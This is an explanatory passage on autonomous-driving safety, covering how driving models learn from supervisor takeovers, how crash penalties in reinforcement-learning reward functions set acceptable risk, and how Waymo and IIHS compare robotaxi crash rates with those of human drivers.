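The formula shifts the path the car followed from Δ seconds later so that it starts at the car's current position. The researchers keep the shifted path only if its initial speed is within 5 metres per second of the car's current speed and its initial direction is within 30 degrees of the car's current direction.

A shifted path may no longer fit the road. At 10 metres per second, a right turn shifted two seconds earlier begins 20 metres too soon and may cross the pavement. Some of the shifted paths in the study left the road, so the researchers needed other candidates. They added the 32 paths that the driving model had considered, plus three randomly stretched or compressed versions of each. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, this gives 134 candidates.

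A separate neural network, the scorer, then gives each candidate a score based on the scene. It learns partly by imitation. For each moment, training raises the score of the candidate closest to the path the car took, excluding the recorded path itself. Moments in the six seconds before a takeover count a tenth as much as others, because the driving then is suspect.

For those six seconds, the scorer also learns from a preference loss, which pushes the score of the recorded path below a type of average of the others:

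loss = ln(1 + e^(r − a))

Here r is the score of the recorded path, and a is the logarithm of the average of e^(score) over the alternatives. The loss is about 2.13 when r is 2 points above a, 0.69 when they are equal, and 0.13 when r is 2 points below a. Training reduces the loss by lowering r relative to a. It doesn't treat any particular alternative as correct, since the car never drove any of them to the end.

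The same loss can help when a driver takes over needlessly. The recorded path then ends with an unnecessary swerve or stop, and the best replacement may be the system's plan from before the takeover, which is one of the candidates.

In the final step, the highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target, but only within the six seconds before a takeover and only if its score is higher by more than 0.1. Otherwise, the model keeps learning from the recorded path. The researchers then retrain the parts of the driving model that propose and choose paths. They use the scorer only for training, so the car needs no extra computing power on the road.

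The scorer does not reliably choose the best candidate. In a test on ordinary human driving, its choice was on average 1.56 metres from the human's path over six seconds, compared with 5.00 metres for a random choice and 0.33 metres for the best candidate. The restrictions on replacing targets limit the harm from its poor choices.

### The same takeover under three methods

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) towards a van waiting at a red light, and the system doesn't slow down. The supervisor takes over 16 metres from the van, brakes hard at 7.5 metres per second squared, and stops 1 metre short. Two seconds earlier, the car was 46 metres away. Braking gently from there, at 2.5 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in the same place, so the model should ideally learn to start braking at that earlier point.

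HG-DAgger uses only the driving after the takeover. The model learns to brake hard when it is travelling at full speed 16 metres from a stationary van. This is useful in an emergency, but the model learns nothing from the log about what to do at 46 metres, so it may well reach 16 metres at full speed again.

RLIF gives the last decision before the takeover a score of −1. Earlier decisions receive part of the penalty because they led to the takeover. If the system makes ten decisions a second and the penalty shrinks by 5% with each step back, the decision one second earlier scores about −0.6 and the one two seconds earlier about −0.36. The model learns that keeping its speed was bad, but not what it should have done instead. Braking gently would avoid the penalty, but stopping in the middle of the road 200 metres before the light might avoid it too.

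*Improving While Deployed* looks for a better path starting 46 metres from the van. Each of the first four half-second shifts starts the supervisor's braking 7.5 metres earlier, so those paths stop 8.5, 16, 23.5 and 31 metres short of the van. The 2.5-second shift begins half a second into the braking, when the car had slowed to 11.25 metres per second, and that path stops about 37.6 metres short. All the shifted paths brake as hard as the supervisor did, because shifting changes only the timing. A gentle stop has to come from the driving model's own plans or their variations. If the half-second shift scores highest, the model learns to keep its speed for another 1.5 seconds and then brake hard, which is safer than the recording but still unpleasant for the passengers.

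A takeover can be needless, as when a nervous supervisor brakes hard just as the system is about to brake gently. HG-DAgger would then train the model to brake hard for no reason, and RLIF would penalise the good driving that preceded the takeover. The scorer could restore the system's original plan only if it scored that plan highly enough.

### Results on reconstructed scenes

The researchers tested the retrained model on 596 scenes from takeover logs kept out of training. They rebuilt each scene from the car's recordings with a technique that can generate new camera images and lidar readings as the simulated car leaves its original path. In 587 of the scenes, every method produced valid runs. A run succeeded if it passed automated checks, including for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs.

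| Type of scene | Scenes | Original model | Plain imitation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
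| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The original model failed in 171 scenes, the one trained by plain imitation in 145, and the one trained with the new method in 108. Takeover data therefore helped even without correcting for late or needless takeovers, but the correction more than doubled the reduction in failures.

After plain imitation, the model failed in five more scenes than before where another vehicle cut in, and in one more where the car had to pass an obstacle. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that copying late corrections teaches the model to react late, because a car that cuts in leaves little time to respond.

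The results with fewer shifts give stronger evidence that timing matters. With only the half-second shift, the success rate was 75.25%, about the same as for plain imitation. It rose to 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and to 81.48% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Perhaps many of the corrections were more than 1.5 seconds late. But the last increase is surprisingly large, and the study gives no range over repeated training runs, so part of the increase may be due to chance.

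Replacing more of the recorded paths didn't help. The method normally replaced about 34% of the targets before takeovers. Removing the six-second limit and the 0.1 margin raised that share to 78% and lowered the success rate by about two percentage points. A version that, like TakeAD, treated the recorded path as the preferred one replaced 29% and succeeded in only 76.31% of scenes. Treating the supervisor's response as the right answer makes sense when the supervisor is PDM-Lite, but much less when it is a person who reacts late.

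The test's main weakness is that other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated car did. As in the replays of single takeovers, this can create false crashes and hide real ones. The errors could favour either model, and they matter most where the new model drives very differently from the recording.

The success rates are also weak evidence about ordinary driving, since all the scenes come from takeover logs. The study reports no road test of the retrained model. A natural next step would be to measure the takeover rate before and after an update.

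### What companies say about using takeovers

Companies publish much less than academic researchers about how they train on takeovers. The most detailed accounts come from papers with co-authors at Chinese companies. Besides *Improving While Deployed*, these include TakeAD, with co-authors at Changan, TakeVLA, with co-authors at the electric-car maker Xiaomi, and DRARL, with co-authors at the ride-hailing company Didi. None of these papers shows that a company uses the method in its regular updates.

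Wayve's current methods may have little in common with its 2018 experiment. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, Kendall recalls that the team was "very scrappy" in building that prototype. The article also reports that the model could drive around the block soon after employees collected less than 40 hours of driving data around Cambridge.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems built on the same AI model: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic. If the Critic judges the quality of driving, as its name suggests, it could find bad driving in logs where no human intervened. This would be useful to Waymo because its driverless cars produce no takeovers.

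Tesla has access to far more takeovers, through its customers' supervised driving, than any of these studies used, but it would have to remove a lot of label noise before training a model to imitate them.

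## Setting the cost of a crash in training

RLIF gives every takeover the same penalty, whether the supervisor prevented a death or a scratched bumper. When a model practises in simulation, crashes actually happen, and engineers have to decide how many points to deduct for them. They also give points for progress and comfort, so the size of the crash penalty determines how much risk is worth taking to make progress.

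### A simple reward function

Suppose the engineers score each drive as follows:

score = r × kilometres driven − b × hard stops − C × crashes

With r = 1, b = 0.1 and C = 100, a 10 km drive with three hard stops scores 9.7. The same drive with a crash at the end scores −90.3.

A parked car scores 0. Ignoring comfort, a car that averages D kilometres per crash earns rD points between crashes and then loses C. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked when D is greater than C/r, which is called the indifference point. Here it is 100 km, so a car that crashes every 101 km scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

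Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is one crash per 396,000 km, so the crash rate accepted in the example is about 4,000 times the human rate. To require human-level safety, the engineers would have to set C at about 396,000, or somewhat lower if the penalty also covers minor contacts that nobody reports.

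The same ratio affects how much risk the system takes on the road. With C = 100, a manoeuvre that gains one kilometre of progress is worth up to a 1% chance of a crash.

Fewer crashes always mean a higher score, so the indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. But the incentive to reduce crashes soon becomes very weak. Going from one crash per 10,000 km to one per 400,000 km raises the average score from 0.99 to 0.99975 points per kilometre. Driving 1% faster would add about as much to the total score in the same time.

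### An audit of published reward functions

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues checked reward functions that researchers had used. They collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars from the top robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from respected specialist venues, for a total of 19. They picked 10 arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

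They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does it reward habits instead of results? | 13 of the 19 papers clearly did |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of the 9 that could be tested scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 did |
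| Can the model exploit a loophole? | No disastrous cases, but one racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
| Does it leave out something important? | Example: passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | Example: separate penalties for crashes and repair costs |
| Did the researchers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper describe the training problem fully? | Only 1 of the 10 did |

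Rewarding habits can backfire. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

For the second and third checks, Knox and colleagues estimated the score of three drives: staying parked, crashing halfway, and arriving safely. The indifference point is the share p of safe arrivals at which

score parked = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

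For the simple reward function above, this again works out at one crash per C/r kilometres.

The reward function used to train the first driving models in the simulator CARLA gives one point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculate that destroying the car subtracts only 0.00002 points, as much as the car earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Crashing halfway along a 1 km route scores 501, staying parked scores 0, and arriving scores 1,003. Training would still favour arriving, but a car that couldn't arrive safely would score higher by setting off and crashing than by staying parked.

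Only two reward functions scored staying parked above crashing. The stricter one is from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. On its 40-metre route, arriving scores −31, staying parked until time runs out scores −120, and crashing scores about −2,342. (The paper gives −516 for the crash, which leaves out the effect of speed, but the result that follows is correct.) Driving therefore scores higher on average than staying parked if more than 96.2% of trips succeed, which means less than one crash per 1.02 km. Under the other function, the limit is one crash per 0.11 km.

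LeTS-Drive's function would allow a crash rate about 2,000 times as high as the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These results depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but errors in those assumptions could hardly explain a 2,000-fold gap. One of the seven functions that favoured crashing was written for a racing video game, where road safety is irrelevant. The researchers were trying to get models to learn at all, and the results don't show that anyone put such a model on a public road.

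The audit may even overstate how much weight the systems give to a crash, because it counts all points equally regardless of when they come, while nearly all the papers discount later points during training. CIRL, one of the ten systems, multiplies points by 0.9 for every tenth of a second of delay. Three seconds before a crash, its 100-point crash penalty therefore counts for only about 4 points.

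### Newer reward functions

Recent reward functions do better at ranking a crash below staying parked. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) gives −1 for a crash, 0 for staying parked and 1 for a full drive. But driving then scores higher on average than staying parked as soon as more than half the drives end without a crash, so this reward function still fails the risk check badly.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses only penalties in its reward function. The car loses points for hitting something moving or stationary, for straying more than 2 metres from the path a human took, and for pointing more than 40 degrees away from the human's direction. A car parked on that path loses nothing unless something hits it, so under this reward function progress is never worth risking a crash. The function also gives the car almost no reason to move. That incentive comes from imitation learning, which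 the researchers mix in at one training step for every four of reinforcement learning. This ratio therefore affects the balance between safety and progress, and it is much harder to compare with a human crash rate than a penalty is.

Other researchers make some rewards conditional on safety. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, 2026) rewards the model for trying unfamiliar paths, but only those that meet a safety threshold. Of the thresholds tested, 0.9 gave the best overall driving score.

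Some rewards still create poor incentives. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the rewards in use, a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car would also receive. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most current methods combine several sources of reward, such as fixed rules and trained critic models. A trained critic may have no written crash penalty to inspect, but engineers could still have it score the three drives from Knox and colleagues' audit.

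### Why a very large penalty also fails

Setting C at 400,000 could teach an untrained model to stay parked. If the model crashes every 5 km, it loses about 80,000 points per kilometre, and the easiest way to improve its score is to stop moving. A parked car gains no driving experience, so the model may never learn anything better.

Suppose the model gets past this stage and drives as safely as a human, with one crash per 400,000 km. In a 10,000 km round of training, it has only a 2.5% chance of crashing. Most rounds therefore contain only points for progress and comfort, which encourage faster driving, but a single crash takes away 400,000 points.

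This makes the average score very noisy. If crashes occur at random, the score per kilometre has a standard deviation of about 632 points. Measuring the average with a standard error of 0.1 points would take 40 million km of simulated driving. With C = 100 and a crash every 100 km, the same precision would take 10,000 km.

Some training methods, including RAD's, limit how far the model can change in one update. This limit stops a single crash from ruining the model, but it can also mean that making the penalty ten times larger has much less than ten times the effect.

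Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its intended value as the model improves. They also suggest starting from a model that already drives fairly well.

### Practising crashes in simulation

Engineers can make the penalty apply more often by training the model mostly in dangerous scenes. Gao, Chen and colleagues did this for RAD. They selected 4,305 risky clips of dense traffic from human driving and rebuilt them as 3D scenes, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing.

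Like RLIF's takeover penalty, a crash penalty doesn't indicate what the model should have done instead, so RAD adds guidance based on the direction of the collision. If the car hits something ahead, training makes all the slower options more likely, and if something hits it from behind, training makes all the faster options more likely. If it hits a stationary object on its left, training makes steering to the right more likely.

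| Training | Test scenes with a collision, out of 337 |
|---|---|
| Best rival trained by imitation | 91 |
| RAD, imitation only | 77 |
| RAD, reinforcement learning only | 48 |
| RAD, both, without the hints | 84 |
| RAD, both, with the hints | 30 |

Without the hints, the penalties did not improve on imitation. The result of collisions in 30 of the 337 scenes is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers compared different mixes of the two methods on those same scenes. Other traffic also followed its recorded path whatever the car did. *RAD-2* (2026), a follow-up, reports collisions in 25.0% of scenes on another benchmark, compared with 28.1% for RAD. RAD's rate in its own test was 8.9%, so these percentages depend heavily on the choice of scenes.

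*World Engine* (2026) goes further by varying the traffic. It first trains a model by imitation and runs it on recorded scenes to find those where its planned path would hit something or leave the road. It rebuilds these scenes in 3D and uses a traffic model to generate new versions in which, for example, another car cuts in. The driving model then practises with a reward for safety, progress and comfort, and a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour. The training also includes ordinary driving.

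The tests used 288 rare, dangerous scenes, each lasting four seconds. A run succeeded if the car neither hit anything nor left the road.

| Further training | Success rate | Progress score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Ordinary recorded driving | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Fixed replays of generated dangerous scenes | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Interactive scenes without the traffic model | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
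| Full method | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

The full method cut failures by more than half, and the car made slightly more progress than with the original model. Training on fixed replays prevented almost as many failures, but the car made far less progress.

The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's driver assistance system, which they had already trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%. Collisions with moving road users in ordinary scenes fell by 13.2%, so the extra training on rare scenes did not make everyday driving worse.

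A road test in Shanghai is much weaker evidence. The retrained model drove about 200 km without a disengagement, while the original needed one safety-critical intervention. But a system that needs an intervention every 200 km on average would have about a 37% chance of completing the test without one.

Simulated crashes are useful only if the simulator represents dangerous situations accurately. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving logs contain almost only encounters that ended safely, so simulators trained on them misrepresent dangerous situations. Yang, Chitta and colleagues, in *ReSim*, likewise found that simulators trained only on expert driving represent hazardous behaviour poorly. World Engine alters real scenes to make them more dangerous, but it can't find a type of failure that never appears in the logs. Its images also get worse as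 the car moves away from the recorded path, and its simulated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than its cars.

### Limits and priorities

When a reward function adds up points, enough of one thing can always compensate for another. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the car loses points by waiting, it may eventually score higher by driving into the obstacle. One reward function that Knox and colleagues examined subtracts 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision, so a blocked car loses as much by waiting ten seconds as by crashing.

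One alternative is to rank priorities strictly, with safety above progress and comfort, so that no amount of time saved can justify a crash. But if even the smallest reduction in risk outranks any amount of progress, the car again does best by staying parked. These systems therefore use thresholds that somebody has to choose, and they consider the next priority only when the risk is below the threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer "rulebooks", which rank rules without such thresholds and can learn some of the ranking from data.

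Engineers can also set a hard limit on the crash rate, such as one crash per 400,000 km, and train the model to make as much progress as possible within it. A common method automatically raises the crash penalty while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. An advantage of this approach is that engineers state the acceptable risk openly. However, the crash rate is still hard to measure, because at one crash per 400,000 km most training rounds contain no crashes.

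### Severity and money

A flat penalty is the same for scraping a bumper as for killing a pedestrian. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else. LeTS-Drive sets the penalty at 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is 4,500 points for a crash at 2 metres per second and 225,500 at 15 metres per second (34 mph). But the formula doesn't include what the car hits, so the penalty is far larger for hitting a bin at 15 metres per second than for hitting a child at 5.

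Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity and on who was hit, and a smaller penalty for dangerous situations, such as a short time to collision. The smaller penalty lets the model learn from danger before it crashes.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, so that nobody has to make up a way to weigh lost time against injuries and deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of preventing one death at $14.2 million, using 2025 as the base year. This value is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

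Deaths are only part of the cost of crashes. NHTSA estimated that crashes in 2019 cost the United States $340 billion in economic losses, or nearly $1.4 trillion including lost life and quality of life. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so crashes cost roughly 10 cents a mile in economic losses, or 42 cents in total. Insurance premiums cover only part of this cost. In 4brad's *Designing a metric to measure robocar safety*, Brad Templeton, who once worked on Google's cars, estimates premiums at about 6 cents a mile and notes that some people put the true cost of crashes at up to four times what insurers pay.

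A reward function that uses official values for crash harm can still accept a car that is more dangerous than a human driver. Suppose each kilometre of a robotaxi trip is worth $1 to the people involved. If the function counts only deaths, at $14.2 million each, it favours driving as long as the car kills fewer than one person per 14.2 million km. Human drivers cause about one death per 161 million km, so the function would accept 11 times their rate. If it counted all the harm in NHTSA's wider estimate, it would still accept about four times the human level.

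A robotaxi trip should be compared with the same trip driven by a human rather than with staying parked, because most passengers would otherwise take a human-driven car. The trip would be worth about the same either way, so only the difference in crash costs should count. By that comparison, the robotaxi has to be at least as safe as the human driver, whatever the trip is worth.

The official value changes over time and is disputed. It was $9.1 million in 2012, and a company that updated its figure every year would have raised its penalty for a death by 56% since then. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, and in February 2026 it withdrew the guidance over legal and fairness concerns, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Engineers who set a crash penalty also have to choose whether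 to value some lives more than others, and using a single number for everyone makes that choice by default.

The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves. Using it in a robotaxi's reward function also raises a question of consent, because it would set a passenger's time against the life of a pedestrian who gains nothing from the trip. If the penalty were instead based only on what the company would have to pay in fines and settlements, it would leave out any harm for which the company never pays.

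## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

An obvious way to test a robotaxi's safety is to compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. Companies, police officers and transport departments collect crash and mileage data for different purposes and define a crash differently, so researchers have to match the definitions before they can compare the rates.

### What the Standing General Order requires

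In the United States, counts of driverless-car crashes come mainly from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021 to help it find defects. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if their driving system or driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if it switched off just before impact. A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes abruptly and the driver behind swerves into a post. Companies that fail to report risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

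An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 relaxed the rules. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes both versions.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Within 1 day, with an update within 10 | Within 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | Within 5 days for driving systems, no report for driver assistance |
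| Other crashes of driving systems | All, monthly | Monthly, if the damage exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| Crash that concerns several companies | Each reports it | One report is enough, unless another company knows something different |
| Month without crashes | Report confirming this | No report |

The new threshold for minor crashes makes it harder to compare reported crash rates across years. If a van rolls into a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. Suppose a fleet used to report 10 crashes per million miles, and 3 of them were this minor. Its reported rate would have fallen by 30% in June 2025 with no change in how its cars drove.

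The order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment. NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to collect the reports. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA asked for three more years of approval and decided to keep the rules unchanged for now.

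NHTSA wants to replace the order with a permanent regulation. It announced that it would propose one when the order was still due to expire in April 2026, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In May 2026 the regulation was still at the planning stage, and no proposal seems to have appeared since. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a separate NHTSA project on how to test driving systems and track their safety, which would not replace the order. The first request for public comment on that project is planned for October 2026.

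Some crashes may never be reported to NHTSA, because a company has to report only those it knows about. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their cars remotely to be required to look for crashes. The problem is probably much smaller for robotaxis, whose operators watch their fleets closely.

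In May, NHTSA declined to make companies report their mileage as well as their crashes. It describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning tool for defects, not a way to compare technologies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Without mileage, a crash count can't be turned into a rate and compared with the rate for human drivers. For example, IIHS found 10 crashes involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for a person to report to the police. Human drivers have about 4 such crashes per million miles. The Zoox rate would be 5 if the vehicles drove 2 million miles in that period, and 1 if they drove 10 million.

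### Choosing an outcome and counting crashes

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can check its comparison with human drivers. The company says it follows the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of recommended practices for such studies that is being developed into an international standard. The checklist's lead author, John Scanlon, also led the study behind Waymo's human benchmarks, so the checklist is not an independent test of Waymo's methods.

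The first step is to choose an outcome, preferably before seeing the results. Minor scrapes are common, but people often don't report them, and they are weak evidence about the risk of injury. Deaths matter most but are too rare to compare yet. Waymo concentrates on three outcomes in between: crashes with any injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a serious injury or death. Injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars count too.

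Next, the researchers count the driverless crashes, using the same definition as the human data. Waymo starts from its federal reports and removes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases don't count an untouched car as a crashed vehicle. It also removes crashes in which its car was legally parked, and keeps all others regardless of who was at fault.

This makes the definitions match, but it omits some harm from both counts. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane, a crash counts when another car hits the robotaxi, but not when the other driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist. Human drivers also cause crashes of this kind, but if robotaxis cause more of them, the comparison won't show it.

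The 2025 amendment may also have left some injury crashes out of Waymo's count. As written, the order doesn't require a company to report a crash in which another car bumps a robotaxi, does less than $1,000 of damage, and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no need to go to hospital, although Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. Probably few crashes are missing, since a robotaxi's sensors are expensive to repair and a company can report more than it has to. But almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes, so it would be worth checking how many go unreported.

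### Miles and units

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in the five areas it uses for the comparison. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that makes about 182 crashes.

The human rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles is as safe as they are, but it would look twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

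This mistake is easy to make because official statistics often give the number of crashes. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to crash almost 80% more often if someone compared its rate with the 1.9 figure.

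The RAVE checklist also recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash, because gains in miles per crash are misleading. An improvement from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while an equal gain of 250,000 miles, from 750,000 to 1 million, reduces it by only a quarter.

### Building a human benchmark for the same roads

Human crash rates vary so much between places that a national average would be a poor benchmark. Waymo estimates the human rate at 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. It calculates these rates from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use and excluding freeways.

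Some parts of a county are also more dangerous than others, and robotaxis don't drive in the same places as human drivers. Waymo therefore weights each area's human crash rate by that area's share of Waymo's miles.

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their citywide rate is (0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.8. A robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, and human drivers with the same mix would have a rate of (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 4.8. If the fleet has 3 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 7% higher than the citywide human rate but 38% lower than the adjusted human rate. The adjusted comparison is the fair one because both rates reflect the same mix of central and suburban driving.

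The adjustment can't account for time of day because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more late-night driving than most people, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. The comparison also provides no evidence about driving in snow, since none of the cities gets much of it.

### Correcting for unreported crashes

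Robotaxi companies have to tell NHTSA about crashes that an ordinary driver might settle with an apology. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. The recorded crashes are therefore 68% of the total, and Waymo corrects for this by dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68:

corrected rate = recorded rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

The recorded rate must have been about 2.56 crashes per million miles, which is 68% of 3.77. Adding 32% to the recorded rate would give 3.38, which is too low because the missing crashes are 32% of all crashes, not of the recorded ones.

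The correction adds about 327 crashes to the number human drivers would be expected to have over Waymo's mileage.

| Share of human injury crashes that go unreported | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.56 | 74% |
| 32% | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not hold in its cities. Even without any correction, its cars have about a quarter as many injury crashes as human drivers.

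Airbag deployments provide a useful check. Waymo doesn't correct these for underreporting, because nobody has estimated how many go unreported, and its rate is still 82% lower than that of human drivers. Airbag deployments are also easier to confirm than minor injuries such as a sore neck.

### The result and its interval

Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been expected to have about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's 182 is 82% fewer.

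Chance has only a small effect on a count of this size. If crashes occur at random, a count of 182 is compatible with a true average of about 157 to 210 over the same distance, or 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from Waymo's count, because the human figures are based on billions of miles. The range doesn't account for errors in the benchmark, and the choice of correction alone can change the result more than chance can.

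| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes by Waymo's cars, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, so its percentage is much less certain than the others.

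The overall figure also depends heavily on one city. The crash counts below come from rounded rates, so they are approximate and don't add up exactly.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 180 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 553 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 167 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 68 | 84% |
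| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 56 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected from human drivers. Excluding San Francisco, the reduction would be 73%. If San Francisco's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would be 76%. A large error in that benchmark would therefore change the 82% figure, but Waymo's cars would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

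The size of the reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. Rear-end crashes were only 48% lower, with 88 compared with an expected 169. A driving system, like a human supervisor, can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

### The IIHS study

IIHS published an independent comparison in July 2026. Its researchers started with the federal reports from all companies for 2021 to 2024 and deleted hundreds of duplicates. They then removed crashes that happened off public roads or while the driving system was off, along with reports in which no real crash had taken place, which left 736 crashes.

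In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged for each one whether a reasonable person would have called the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. A crash always counted as reportable if an airbag deployed. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, it probably didn't count. Only 22% of the crashes counted, including those that were "maybe" reportable.

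Waymo cars in driverless operation were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Accounting only for chance, the reduction could be from about 60% to 76%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is unreliable because Waymo began limited service there only in 2024, and a single crash can reverse the result in a small sample. For example, if human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes, a fleet with 2 crashes has 5% more than expected, while a fleet with 1 has 47% fewer.

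Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. This fits Waymo's own figures, which show a much smaller reduction in rear-end crashes than in most other types.

Reading the descriptions by hand worked for the 736 crashes that IIHS judged, but Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of crashes involving driving systems every year, more than seven times as many as in the whole study. A common definition of a reportable crash and compulsory mileage reports would remove most of this work.

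### Why the two results differ

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Crashes with any injury | Crashes a person would report to the police |
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
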